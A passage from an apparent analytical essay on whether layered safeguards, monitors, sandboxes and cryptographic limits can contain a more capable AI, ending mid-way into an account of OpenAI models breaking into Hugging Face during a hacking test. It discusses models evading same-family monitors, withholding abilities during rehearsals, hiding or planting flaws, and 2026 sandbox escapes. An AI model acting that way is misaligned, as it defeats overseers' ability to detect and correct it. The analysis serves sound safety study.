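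An adversary can also change which safeguards are strong. The best safeguard in the seven-layer stack let through 3% of attempts under one kind of attack but 19% under another, even though the second attacker had about a thirtieth of the search budget. One filter blocked every prompt of one kind but none of another. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a safeguard's strength and its difference from the other layers both depend on who is attacking and on which model the safeguards protect.

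A misaligned model could be especially good at evading a monitor from the same model family. Ghanem points out that a model tends to regard its own kinds of mistakes as normal, so a monitor with similar training will tend to let them pass. This can happen without any intent to deceive, but a model that did intend to deceive could consider what it would overlook as a monitor and do that. Ghanem cites Goel and colleagues, who found that models' errors are becoming more alike as the models become more capable. If that continues, using the best available models to monitor one another will provide less protection over time, though nobody has yet measured the effect across a whole system of AI builders, defenders and testers.

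### Choosing layers that differ

Supporters of layered safeguards can reply that this is a reason to choose layers more carefully. Knight and Leveson noted that hardware engineers already look for common failure modes and change the design to remove them, rather than trusting separate design teams to produce different faults by luck.

The evidence that buying models from different companies makes AI safeguards fail more independently is poor. Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families. When Yang added a judge from another company, its errors matched those of the existing judges about as closely as the existing judges' errors matched one another. Ghanem's explanation is that companies train their models on much of the same public text and code, so changing the supplier leaves much of the common cause of errors in place.

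Safeguards differ more when they work in different ways. Ghanem distinguishes three kinds:

- Learned checks, such as AI monitors and content classifiers, recognize patterns from training. They can catch threats that nobody described in advance, but they tend to share blind spots with the models they check.
- Deterministic checks apply fixed rules, such as a ban on certain commands. They don't share those blind spots, but they catch only what the rules cover.
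- Formal verification uses a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property. It is the least like the others and usually covers the least.

Yang's results support mixing different kinds of safeguards. For each possible group of three AI judges, Yang counted the dangerous actions that all three missed but an added safeguard caught. If a referral to a human counts as a miss, the fixed rules caught 86 such actions across the four groups and a fourth judge caught 22. If it counts as a catch, the figures are 31 and 21. Improving one layer doesn't necessarily improve the whole stack, though. An extra pack of rules lowered the rule layer's own miss rate by 20% but stopped nothing that the three judges had all missed.

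Yang found no correlation between the failures of fixed rules and those of judges in the main test, but says this didn't establish independence. On another team's collection of dangerous commands, the rules and judges failed together more often, about midway between independence and complete overlap. The rules weren't written for cloud services, and they missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set of cloud actions. An attacker who knows the rules can also write a command that none of them matches.

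People could provide another kind of check, but only if they form their own view. Ghanem warns that a reviewer who reads the AI's verdict first is no longer independent of it. Containment is probably even more different. A computer with no network connection stays disconnected whether or not the model's training generalized badly. Containment might still fail, for example through a staff mistake, but such causes have little to do with why a monitor misclassifies a model's behavior.

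People who favor a halt reply that capability may itself be a common cause of failure. A model that becomes much better at finding weaknesses could improve at fooling monitors, persuading reviewers and breaking out of sandboxes all at once. The layers might then fail together, even if for different technical reasons, because one system had become good enough to defeat each of them. On this view, β is small for today's models and rises as they improve, so measurements made now would give false confidence later. None of the 2026 experiments tests this, because none used a system more capable than the people who designed its safeguards.

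Better experiments wouldn't fully settle whether safeguards fail independently. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low. To be 95% confident that a stack of safeguards fails less than once in ten billion attempts, testers would need about 30 billion attempts without a failure. Only two of Yang's 560 dangerous actions got past all five safeguards, which is too few to give more than a rough estimate of the true rate.

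A company can still rule out high failure rates by testing its safeguards together instead of multiplying their individual scores. To show the very low failure rates that a catastrophic risk would demand, it would need another kind of argument, such as a proof. A proof can cover every case without testing each one, but only for a property that someone has stated exactly, and Ghanem notes that a mistake in the specification will pass every check that relies on it.

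## What mathematics and physics say about containing a more capable system

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) contains the best-known proof about containing a superintelligence. It proves that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether running it will harm people, and concludes that total containment is impossible in principle. The theorem is sound, but it rules out less than the title suggests.

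### From halting to harm

The proof builds on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a computer program will eventually stop or run forever. In the 1930s, Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can do this correctly for every program and input.

If somebody had such a procedure, called Halt, a programmer could use it to write another program, Contrary, which takes a program's code as its input. Contrary runs Halt to predict whether that program would stop if given its own code, and then does the opposite of what Halt predicts. When Contrary is given its own code, it runs forever if Halt predicts that it will stop, and stops if Halt predicts that it will run forever. Halt is wrong either way, so a procedure that is always right can't exist.

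Alfonseca and colleagues show that predicting harm is at least as hard. They suppose that a procedure called Harm always predicts correctly whether a program will harm people. For any program T and input I, they then construct a new program, HaltHarm, with two steps:

1. Run T on I, in isolation from the outside world.
2. Carry out an action that harms people.

Step 1 can't hurt anybody, and HaltHarm reaches step 2 only if T stops. So HaltHarm is harmful exactly when T stops. Anyone who had Harm could apply it to HaltHarm and learn whether T stops, for any T and I. Turing proved that nobody can do that in every case, so Harm can't exist.

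The paper extends its result from programs to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program on any input and could carry out at least one harmful action. By its definition, a superintelligence is containable only if some control strategy blocks it when it would do harm and lets it act otherwise. That strategy would have to compute Harm, so no algorithm can carry it out in every case.

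### What the proof leaves open

The proof doesn't depend on a system's intelligence, so it applies equally to phone apps. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove that opening an app won't set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day. They doubt that people can be as confident in practice about a superintelligence, but concede that computability theory can't settle this, so any argument that a superintelligence is harder to contain than an app needs a different basis.

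A safeguard can also avoid the problem by refusing whatever it can't verify. A program could check the even numbers above 2 one by one and launch a missile if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. To tell whether this program is dangerous, someone would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742. But a gatekeeper could run only programs that come with a checkable proof of harmlessness and reject everything else, including the missile program, without settling the conjecture. Some of the rejected programs would be harmless, so this doesn't meet the paper's definition of containment. According to the paper, people will have to accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate", but this gatekeeper's only errors would be rejections of harmless programs.

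The gatekeeper could make the system much less useful, since a gatekeeper that refuses everything is perfectly safe but useless. The gatekeeper would also need an exact definition of harm, which nobody has for a system that acts in the world.

Another way to avoid the problem is to handle fewer kinds of program. If a program has to stop within a million steps, anyone can run it to find out whether it stops sooner. Engineers already prove that some restricted programs, such as software for scheduling trains, behave as specified. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that this won't help with superintelligence, because a system that deals with epidemics or climate change needs a fully general programming language and information about the whole state of the world. They may be right about the AI itself, but the program that checks its output can be much simpler, just as a program that checks mathematical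 proofs can be much simpler than one that finds them.

Finally, a safeguard can limit what a system does without predicting its behavior. The proof assumes that the harmful action is available, but a computer with no connection to the missile can't launch it, whatever its program computes. Yudkowsky and Soares objected that a channel wide enough to make a boxed AI useful may also be wide enough for it to do harm. That objection is serious, but it doesn't follow from the halting problem.

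Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* adds four other obstacles. Some are philosophical, such as the difficulty of writing down a complete moral code. The most relevant to current plans is unverifiability, which rests on Löb's theorem. Roughly, a consistent formal system can't in general prove that its own reasoning is reliable. An AI that acted only on proofs would therefore struggle to certify a more powerful successor. This complicates using each generation of models to vet the next, although developers plan to rely on tests and probabilities, not complete proofs.

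Haider argues that containment is impossible and concludes that people should give up on perfect control and instead manage risk with guardrails such as monitoring and human oversight. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whom Alfonseca and colleagues quote, concludes instead that nobody should ever let an AI out of its box. They disagree about how much remaining risk is tolerable, and the theorem does not set that level.

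### Limits that bind the attacker

Mathematics and physics limit a superintelligence too. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, by Vermeer and Heitzenrater, summarizes a report they wrote for RAND, an American research organization. They hypothesize that people can build reliable safeguards on limits that no intelligence can overcome. These limits come from computational complexity, information theory and the difficulty of manipulating the physical world. They don't claim that a perfect defense is possible.

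They borrow four terms from security engineering:

- Primitives are the basic building blocks, which rest on mathematics or physics. A cipher is one.
- Protocols define how the primitives interact, such as the steps by which two people exchange keys and then messages.
- Practices are the real-world rules that keep a protocol usable, such as who may hold a key.
- Threat models describe precisely what the attacker can do.

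The last of these matters most for the argument about superintelligence. Engineers can't design a system to withstand an attacker who can do anything, so "secure" always means secure against a particular set of abilities. Vermeer and Heitzenrater want people to treat superintelligence as an extraordinarily capable attacker that still has limits, and then ask which of those limits a defense can use.

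In their example, Alice sends a message to Bob, and an AI called AIvan tries to read it. AIvan's assumed abilities grow from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, and Alice and Bob add controls in response. They move their keys offline, where an intruder on their computers can't find them. They put equipment inside Faraday shielding, a conductive enclosure that blocks radio signals. They adopt post-quantum ciphers, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and is used only once.

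Suppose Alice wants to send YES. She numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25 and adds a random three-letter key, DQH, going back to A after Z. The result is BUZ, and Bob subtracts DQH to recover YES. AIvan sees only BUZ. If the key had been OUB, the same BUZ would have meant NAY. There are 26^3, or 17,576, possible keys, all equally likely, and each turns BUZ into a different three-letter text. AIvan could try every key and would only end up with a list of every possible message. In symbols, for any message m and intercepted text c,

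P(m | c) = P(m)

Seeing BUZ should not change AIvan's estimate of what the message says. Neither more computing power nor a cleverer algorithm helps, because BUZ contains no information about the message.

This guarantee is as strong as any in security, but it is narrow. The key has to be truly random, stay secret and never be reused. To send a gigabyte safely, Alice and Bob must already share a gigabyte of key, which is why hardly anyone uses one-time pads on the internet. The pad doesn't protect a message from tampering, either. If AIvan guessed that Alice had written YES, he could replace BUZ with QQF, and Bob would subtract his key and read NAY.

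Keeping a secret from an AI is also different from containing it. A one-time pad prevents an AI that lacks the key from reading a message, but it doesn't stop an agent from misusing files or passwords that it needs for its job.

### Ciphers that nobody has proved secure

Most encryption relies on short keys instead. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, far too many to try one at a time. But when the message is much longer than the key, nearly every wrong key produces gibberish, so an attacker with unlimited time could recognize the right one. The cipher is safe only if there is no shortcut, and nobody has proved that for any practical short-key cipher.

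Such a proof would also settle whether P equals NP, the best-known open question in computer science. The question is roughly whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. A computer can quickly check a key, so if P equaled NP, it could also find the key quickly, at least in the sense that the time would grow only as some power of the key's length. A proof that a cipher's key can't be found that quickly would therefore show that P and NP differ. But a proof that they differ wouldn't show that any particular cipher is safe.

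People believe in this kind of hardness largely because so many have failed to find a shortcut. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a draft from about two years earlier that lists reasons for thinking P and NP differ. One is that many people had worked on the problem without success, which the draft describes as "not mathematical evidence" but worth noting. A more compelling reason, according to the draft, is that a fast method for one central problem would give fast methods for everything in NP.

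In October 2026, AI showed how fragile such beliefs can be. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. Each puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the task is to decide whether some way of setting the variables to true or false satisfies them all. With n variables there are 2^n choices. The hypothesis was that no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth, so that for some fixed c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest puzzles.

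OpenAI announced a refutation on October 26. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the number of steps in its algorithm grows roughly as

2^(O(n × log log n / √(log n)))

As n increases, the ratio of the exponent to n shrinks and eventually falls below any fixed c. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a refutation discovered by an internal Claude model, came a day later. Both companies had their results formalized in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. By late November there was a much simpler argument, described in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026).

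### Why the ciphers still work

Refuting the hypothesis doesn't by itself break any deployed cipher, partly because the improvement appears only for enormous puzzles. If the hidden constant in the formula were 1, the exponent for a puzzle with a million variables would still be about 0.97n. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the algorithm's details that it tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

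Even a better version of the algorithm might not help break ciphers. An attacker would have to translate the search for a key into a 3-SAT puzzle, which has many more variables than the key has bits. Suppose, for illustration, that a 128-bit key becomes a puzzle with 10,000 variables. An algorithm that solved n-variable puzzles in 2^(n/20) steps would need 2^500 steps, while trying every key takes only 2^128. Computational Complexity explains that the result gives nothing new for other famous hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT causes the same sort of expansion.

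The hypothesis was never much of a guarantee for ciphers anyway, because it was about the hardest puzzles of each size, and a cipher needs nearly every key to be hard to find. *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that such hardness results limit even a superintelligence that has to solve every instance of a problem, but that any particular instance may have a regularity that makes it easy.

The refutation didn't break encryption, but it weakened one reason for trusting it, because twenty-seven years of human failure turned out to be poor evidence about what AI would find. RAND's proposal counts computational complexity among the limits that a superintelligence can't overcome. Some of those limits are theorems, including the undecidability of the halting problem, but the ones that protect everyday encryption are conjectures. A threat model for a superintelligence therefore has to include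 the discovery of algorithms that no person has thought of.

Weaknesses in real ciphers followed within weeks. On December 2, US security agencies disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies said the flaws don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency.

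The public can't judge how serious this is because neither the government nor the companies have identified the affected ciphers. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that most academic cryptographers have stayed silent too. Soghoian also warns against confusing the secret discoveries with the lattice cryptography research that Anthropic published on November 30. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, experts told Geller (2026) that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they still advised businesses to switch quickly.

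The result is mixed for RAND's proposal. AIvan's victims had already moved to post-quantum ciphers, which these discoveries don't break. But those ciphers also rely on the unproved hardness of other problems. They will become more trustworthy if AI systems keep attacking them and failing, which is why the companies run such tests. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that OpenAI's AI solved 372 major open problems in its October 6 release, under 10% of those it was given. A failure by such a system is better evidence of hardness than a failure by people alone, though it isn't a proof. No discovery about algorithms can weaken the one-time pad, so it needs no such evidence.

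### Broken practices and persuaded people

An attacker who faces an unbreakable cipher will usually look for a weakness elsewhere. A one-time pad is unbreakable only if each key is used once, because subtracting one encrypted message from another with the same key cancels the key out. During the Second World War, Soviet agencies issued some pads twice, and American codebreakers later read some of the messages. Physical isolation has failed in similar ways. The Stuxnet malware reached Iranian nuclear equipment that had no internet connection, probably on a USB drive. Human attackers defeated both protections, so critics of RAND's approach can fairly ask why either should hold against a much smarter system.

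Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept that a capable AI might try to persuade or deceive the people around it, but they reply that persuasion may fail and that a failed attempt may expose the attacker. Defenders can also require several people to approve an action, or divide a secret among them. To divide the digit 7 between two people, a defender can give one a random digit, such as 9, and the other 8, because 9 + 8 ends in 7. Each share alone reveals nothing, for the same reason that BUZ reveals nothing. To learn the digit, the AI has to persuade or deceive both people, however good it is at mathematics.

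Each extra keyholder is another person who might refuse and raise the alarm. But keyholders, like layered safeguards, may fail together, because an argument or a forged emergency that persuades one may well persuade the rest. Nobody has measured how well a superintelligence could persuade or deceive several wary people.

RAND's broader reply is that each control makes the attacker spend more time, computing power or energy, and gives people more chances to notice and respond. This is a reasonable standard when the attacker has to act on machines that the defenders are watching, but not when the attacker copies encrypted data now and breaks the cipher later. Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the US National Security Agency believes adversaries are already collecting data this way. The data's owners get no alarm when someone decrypts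 a copy on another computer, and they can't re-encrypt that copy with a stronger cipher.

Delay also helps only if defenders know they need to use it. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up the replacement of their own vulnerable encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. Even the companies that found the weaknesses need months to protect themselves, and they have those months because their researchers learned of the models' findings and reported them. If a misaligned system discovered such a weakness and concealed it, defenders would not have that time.

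## What computer security shows about attackers and defenders

Security engineers have spent decades defending computers against intelligent opponents, and both sides of the argument about AI draw on their experience. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a defender has to get everything right, because an attacker will find the one case nobody considered. Supporters of layered safeguards answer that banks and hospitals still run on computers, even though attackers regularly get in.

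### Paddy and Brian

*Why Information Security is Hard*, a 2001 paper by the security engineer Ross Anderson, illustrates the attacker's advantage with a hypothetical example. A large program such as Windows 2000 has 1 million bugs, each of which shows up on average once in 1 billion hours of testing. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to steal a list of informers from a British Army computer. He has a day job, so he can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian defends the computer with the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours of testing a year.

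In a year, Paddy can expect to find one bug:

1,000,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 1

Anderson writes that Brian finds 100,000 bugs in the same year, which gives him only a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. This is an arithmetic error that makes Brian's position look better than it is. At the stated rates, Brian finds about 10,000 bugs, or 1% of the total, in 10,000,000 hours. He finds 10,000 times as many bugs as Paddy but still has a 99% chance of missing the one Paddy found.

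Many bugs are useless to an attacker. If only 1% of them affect security, Paddy needs 100 times as much testing. Anderson suggests he could get it by recruiting volunteers or trading information with other groups. The total would still be only 1% of the testing Brian does.

Fixing bugs also helps Brian less than the number of fixes suggests. A program with N bugs, each appearing at a rate of λ per hour, fails at a rate of Nλ. Here that is once every 1,000 hours. After Brian fixes 10,000 bugs, 990,000 remain and the program fails once every 1,010 hours, so a year of his work costs Paddy about ten extra hours. If Brian tests for t hours and fixes everything he finds, the remaining rate is

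Nλe^(−λt)

At 10,000,000 hours a year, he would need about 69 years to halve it.

Real bugs vary in how hard they are to find, and testers usually find the common ones first. Early fixes therefore reduce the failure rate faster than the example implies, and later fixes reduce it more slowly. But Anderson's main point still holds if a system has a great many flaws and different testers find different ones. Guardrails such as monitors and sandboxes are also software, so this point supports the premise that developers must close every harmful route while a capable AI needs only one.

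Anderson also describes ways defenders can overcome their disadvantage. One change may remove many bugs at once, as when a new compiler prevents a whole class of memory errors. Or engineers can make the part that security depends on so small that they can find all its bugs.

### Security by construction

Both remedies come from design, whereas Brian was patching flaws one at a time. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight principles for designing secure systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975).

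| Principle | What it asks of designers |
|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep the design small and simple enough to inspect |
| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse access unless a rule allows it |
| Complete mediation | Check every access, every time |
| Open design | Don't rely on attackers being ignorant of the design |
| Separation of privilege | Require two keys where one might do |
| Least privilege | Give each program and user only the access the job needs |
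| Least common mechanism | Make users share as few parts as possible |
| Psychological acceptability | Make the safe way easy, so that people use it |

Most of these apply directly to AI agents. An agent that has to correct a spreadsheet doesn't need the password to the payroll system. Fail-safe defaults also partly address the worry about routes nobody has imagined. A network that blocks every connection except those on a short list will block connections its designers never thought of, provided the blocking mechanism has no flaws.

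The trusted core of a system is the part that everything else relies on. At Anderson's rate of one bug per 35 lines, a core of 10,000 lines would have fewer than 300 bugs. Paddy would need about 3,500 years to find one, even if Brian did nothing. Anderson didn't expect small cores to become common soon, because they make applications harder to write and operating system makers compete for developers.

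A small core also makes mathematical proof practical. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the innermost part of an operating system and decides what memory and hardware each program may use. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a computer-checked proof that seL4's 8,700 lines of C code do what their specification says for any input, so no request can make the code write past the end of a buffer, for example. Later proofs showed that a correctly configured seL4 prevents programs from reading or changing data without permission.

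The guarantee assumes that the hardware behaves as modeled and that about 600 lines of low-level assembly code and the code that starts the machine are correct. The proof doesn't cover timing, so one program might learn another's secrets from how long operations take. In 2018, researchers disclosed that many common processors leaked data in roughly this way, through a flaw called Spectre. The proof also doesn't cover programs running on top of the kernel. If someone gives an AI agent permission to send files out, seL4 will let it send them.

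Klein's team spent about 20 person-years on the proof, about 11 on seL4 itself and the rest on tools and methods that other projects could reuse. Writing the kernel had taken only about two person-years. At 11 person-years per 8,700 lines, a proof for the 35 million lines of Windows 2000 would take about 44,000 person-years.

The effort did produce something that skilled attackers couldn't break. In a program run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, a team started with control of one compartment of an unmanned helicopter's computer, which ran on seL4. They had the source code and six weeks but failed to get out of the compartment. But they were human, and a more capable attacker might look harder at the assumptions.

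For supporters of guardrails, seL4 shows that Anderson's trap is not inevitable. A company could build a far stronger sandbox for its models than the ordinary kind, and AI may soon make that cheaper, since AI systems already write long computer-checked proofs, such as those for the 3-SAT results. But a useful model must still send output outside its sandbox, and no kernel can judge whether a design or a piece of advice in that output is harmful.

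### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

AI has given both Paddy and Brian many more hours of testing. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, so they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after about a month, the company and roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity.

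One partner was Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. An earlier Claude model had helped Mozilla fix 22 security bugs in Firefox 148. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, Firefox 150 contained fixes for 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. These were zero-days, flaws unknown to the people who could fix them.

Fixes have come much more slowly in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic's scans of open-source projects had found 37,966 possible flaws (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94% to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the projects' maintainers, including some that no outside firm had checked. The maintainers had patched 629, about one in eight of those reported and less than 2% of all the possible flaws.

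The true number of fixes is uncertain. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by the security company VulnCheck, found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's more detailed public ledger. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported a similar mismatch in September, when Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes and the ledger 202. Over the next two months, the dashboard's count rose by 208 and the ledger's by 15. By either count, Anthropic added flaws to its list far faster than people repaired them.

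The flaws may also be less serious than Anthropic's first announcements suggested. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe, according to Garrity. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and rated six others low severity. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) criticized Anthropic for withholding the details outsiders would need to check its claims.

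A serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and in May Anthropic said that some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. A patch protects nobody until users install it. Anthropic found in testing that Mythos Preview can turn known flaws that few users have patched into working attacks, so the delay between a patch's release and its installation has become more dangerous.

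Organizations that repair their own code have done much better. Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Businesses using a publicly available Claude model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The shortage is therefore largely of people with the time and authority to make repairs, and money can partly relieve it. In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

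### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Mozilla thinks AI will eventually favor defenders. When finding a flaw takes months of expensive human effort, an attacker can concentrate on one while the defender has to search everywhere. If finding flaws becomes cheap, the defender can afford to find them all. Mozilla writes, "The defects are finite," and so far it has seen none that an elite human researcher couldn't have found.

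We can test this argument by extending Anderson's example. Suppose AI multiplies both men's testing by the same factor, and Brian fixes every bug he finds.

| Both test this many times as much | Share of all bugs Brian finds in a year | Bugs Paddy finds | Paddy's bugs that Brian missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10% | 10 | 9 |
| 100 | 63% | 100 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 99.995% | 1,000 | 0.05 |

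At first, equal progress helps Paddy, who finds more bugs while Brian still misses a large share of them. By the last row, Brian has found almost all the bugs, and Paddy probably has none left to exploit. Mozilla's optimism and the fear of a dangerous transition could therefore both be right, at different times.

The result depends on Brian fixing the bugs he finds. If he fixed only one in eight, the share of reported flaws that open-source maintainers had patched by November, Paddy would have about 875 usable bugs in the last row. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) agrees that the technology favors defenders, but only if they can patch flaws and get the patches to users quickly.

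The example also assumes that Paddy and Brian search independently. AI tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would help Brian. VulnCheck counted more than 1,600 duplicates among Anthropic's findings by November, up from two in September. VulnCheck suggests that other people are finding the same flaws before they are fixed, though some of the duplicates may be flaws that Claude reported twice.

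Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects attackers to gain more from AI than defenders for now, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). His reason is that an attacking program can detect whether it has succeeded, because the break-in either works or doesn't. Defense has no such clear signal. A failed attack may do the attacker little harm, but a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect, so a person has to consider each step. Chismon says nobody has yet made autonomous defense safe enough to rely on.

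The feared wave of attacks had not arrived by September. Martin writes that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June without a comparable rise in cyberattacks. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly cataloged flaws it could attribute to Anthropic. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports that research released around August's Black Hat security conference found AI was making attacks faster and more numerous without replacing the familiar methods. These findings are reassuring about the first months, but victims often discover break-ins late, and the best models for finding flaws were not yet available to everyone.

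Timing matters in computer security, which helps the case for pacing. Glasswing gave defenders a head start by keeping a model from the public. Such a head start is most valuable when new tools would otherwise help attackers first, but a delay is useful only if people fix flaws during it. The models also keep improving. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic's November model was even better at finding flaws.

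Mozilla's claim that the defects are finite also depends on people continuing to understand their own software. Mozilla warns that, as AI writes more code, programs could become too complex for people to follow, and bugs could grow more complex at least as fast as AI gets better at finding them. If that happened to the software around AI models, AI developers would depend on their own models to check whether it was secure.

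### How well AI companies protect themselves

An attacker who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring or access limits. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues, describes five security levels, each defined by the kinds of attackers it should probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources of a typical attack |
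|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Skilled individuals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading states' ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Leading states' highest priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

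Companies may need government help to reach the top of this scale. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites RAND's finding that stopping a determined state from stealing weights may be impossible without it. The levels also define attacks largely by the human labor they take. If an AI agent can do weeks of a skilled hacker's work cheaply, a small group could mount attacks that used to require a criminal gang's resources.

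In October 2026, researchers at the security startup Cathedral said their AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. The agents got in through third-party software, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (AiSeek, 2026) reports that they reached meeting notes, pay and job-offer details, and messages on Slack, the company's internal chat service.

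Anthropic said the agents had not reached its model weights, its source code or customers' conversations with Claude. Its monitors had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and staff closed the access the same day. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules for outside testers, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

In this intrusion, a layered defense partly worked, since the outer systems failed but the most valuable files stayed out of reach. The intrusion is weak evidence of how well the weights are protected from a real thief, who would not have reported the break-in and might have stayed in the systems. Staff messages could also help such a thief, for example by showing who has access to the weights and how to write those people a convincing request.

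Anderson and Moore find in *The Economics of Information Security* that incentives are becoming as important as technical design in making systems dependable. When a customer disputed a cash withdrawal, banks in the United States once had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain the customer had to prove the bank wrong. British banks spent more on security than American banks, but they became careless and suffered much more fraud.

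By this reasoning, an AI company will tend to protect its models too little, because most of the harm from a theft or a loss of control would fall on other people. Goodwill may offset some of this tendency, and the company would also lose a great deal if its weights were stolen. But the tendency supports Pachocki's and Amodei's view that safety standards should be mandatory, and it applies equally to safeguards against thieves and safeguards against a misaligned model.

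### Where the comparison fails

Computer security works well enough for most purposes because people can recover from its failures. Banks refund stolen money, companies restore files from backups, and engineers study each attack to prevent the next. A bank doesn't need to stop every thief as long as its losses stay below what it earns. People could not recover in this way if a superintelligence took control permanently.

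The long survival of banks and browsers is poor evidence that layered safeguards could contain a superintelligence, because much of that record consists of break-ins that people recovered from. The record is much better evidence about today's models, whose failures have so far been recoverable.

In other ways, though, an AI developer is in a far stronger position than Brian. Brian never met Paddy, couldn't choose Paddy's tools and couldn't stop him from trying again. A developer can examine a model's internals, decide which files and networks it can reach, and switch it off. According to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*, the NCSC recommends using such powers over AI agents, including through tight access control, sandboxes, monitoring and an emergency shutdown.

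A developer can also rehearse the attack by putting copies of a model in a test environment, telling them to break out, and repairing every weakness they find before giving the model real work. Brian's job would have been much easier if Paddy had spent a year showing him every bug he found.

Each of these advantages weakens as models improve. A misaligned model might recognize the rehearsal and withhold its best method. Developers understand only a little of what they see inside a model, and an off switch helps only if somebody notices the danger in time. A model that writes its developer's software has access Paddy never had, because it could plant a flaw as well as look for one. In 2026, several companies' models got out of their test environments even though their developers had all these advantages.

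The developer also has these powers only over copies on its own computers. If a thief takes the weights, or the model copies itself elsewhere, the developer can no longer inspect, restrict or switch off that copy. Everyone else would then have to defend their own systems against it, at the same disadvantage as Brian and with any flaws they had not yet fixed.

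## What the containment failures of 2026 show

Some of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had all of a developer's advantages over these models, but *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company learned of the break-in only about a week later.

OpenAI's own account of the incident contains evidence for two readings. One is that OpenAI had good safeguards and didn't use them, so more careful use of guardrails could prevent a repeat. The other is that a sandbox OpenAI had tested failed anyway, through flaws nobody knew about, and that stronger models will find more such flaws.

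### The test and its safeguards

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent had to exploit a specified software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof that it had got in. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full capabilities so that it could choose suitable safeguards before releasing the models.

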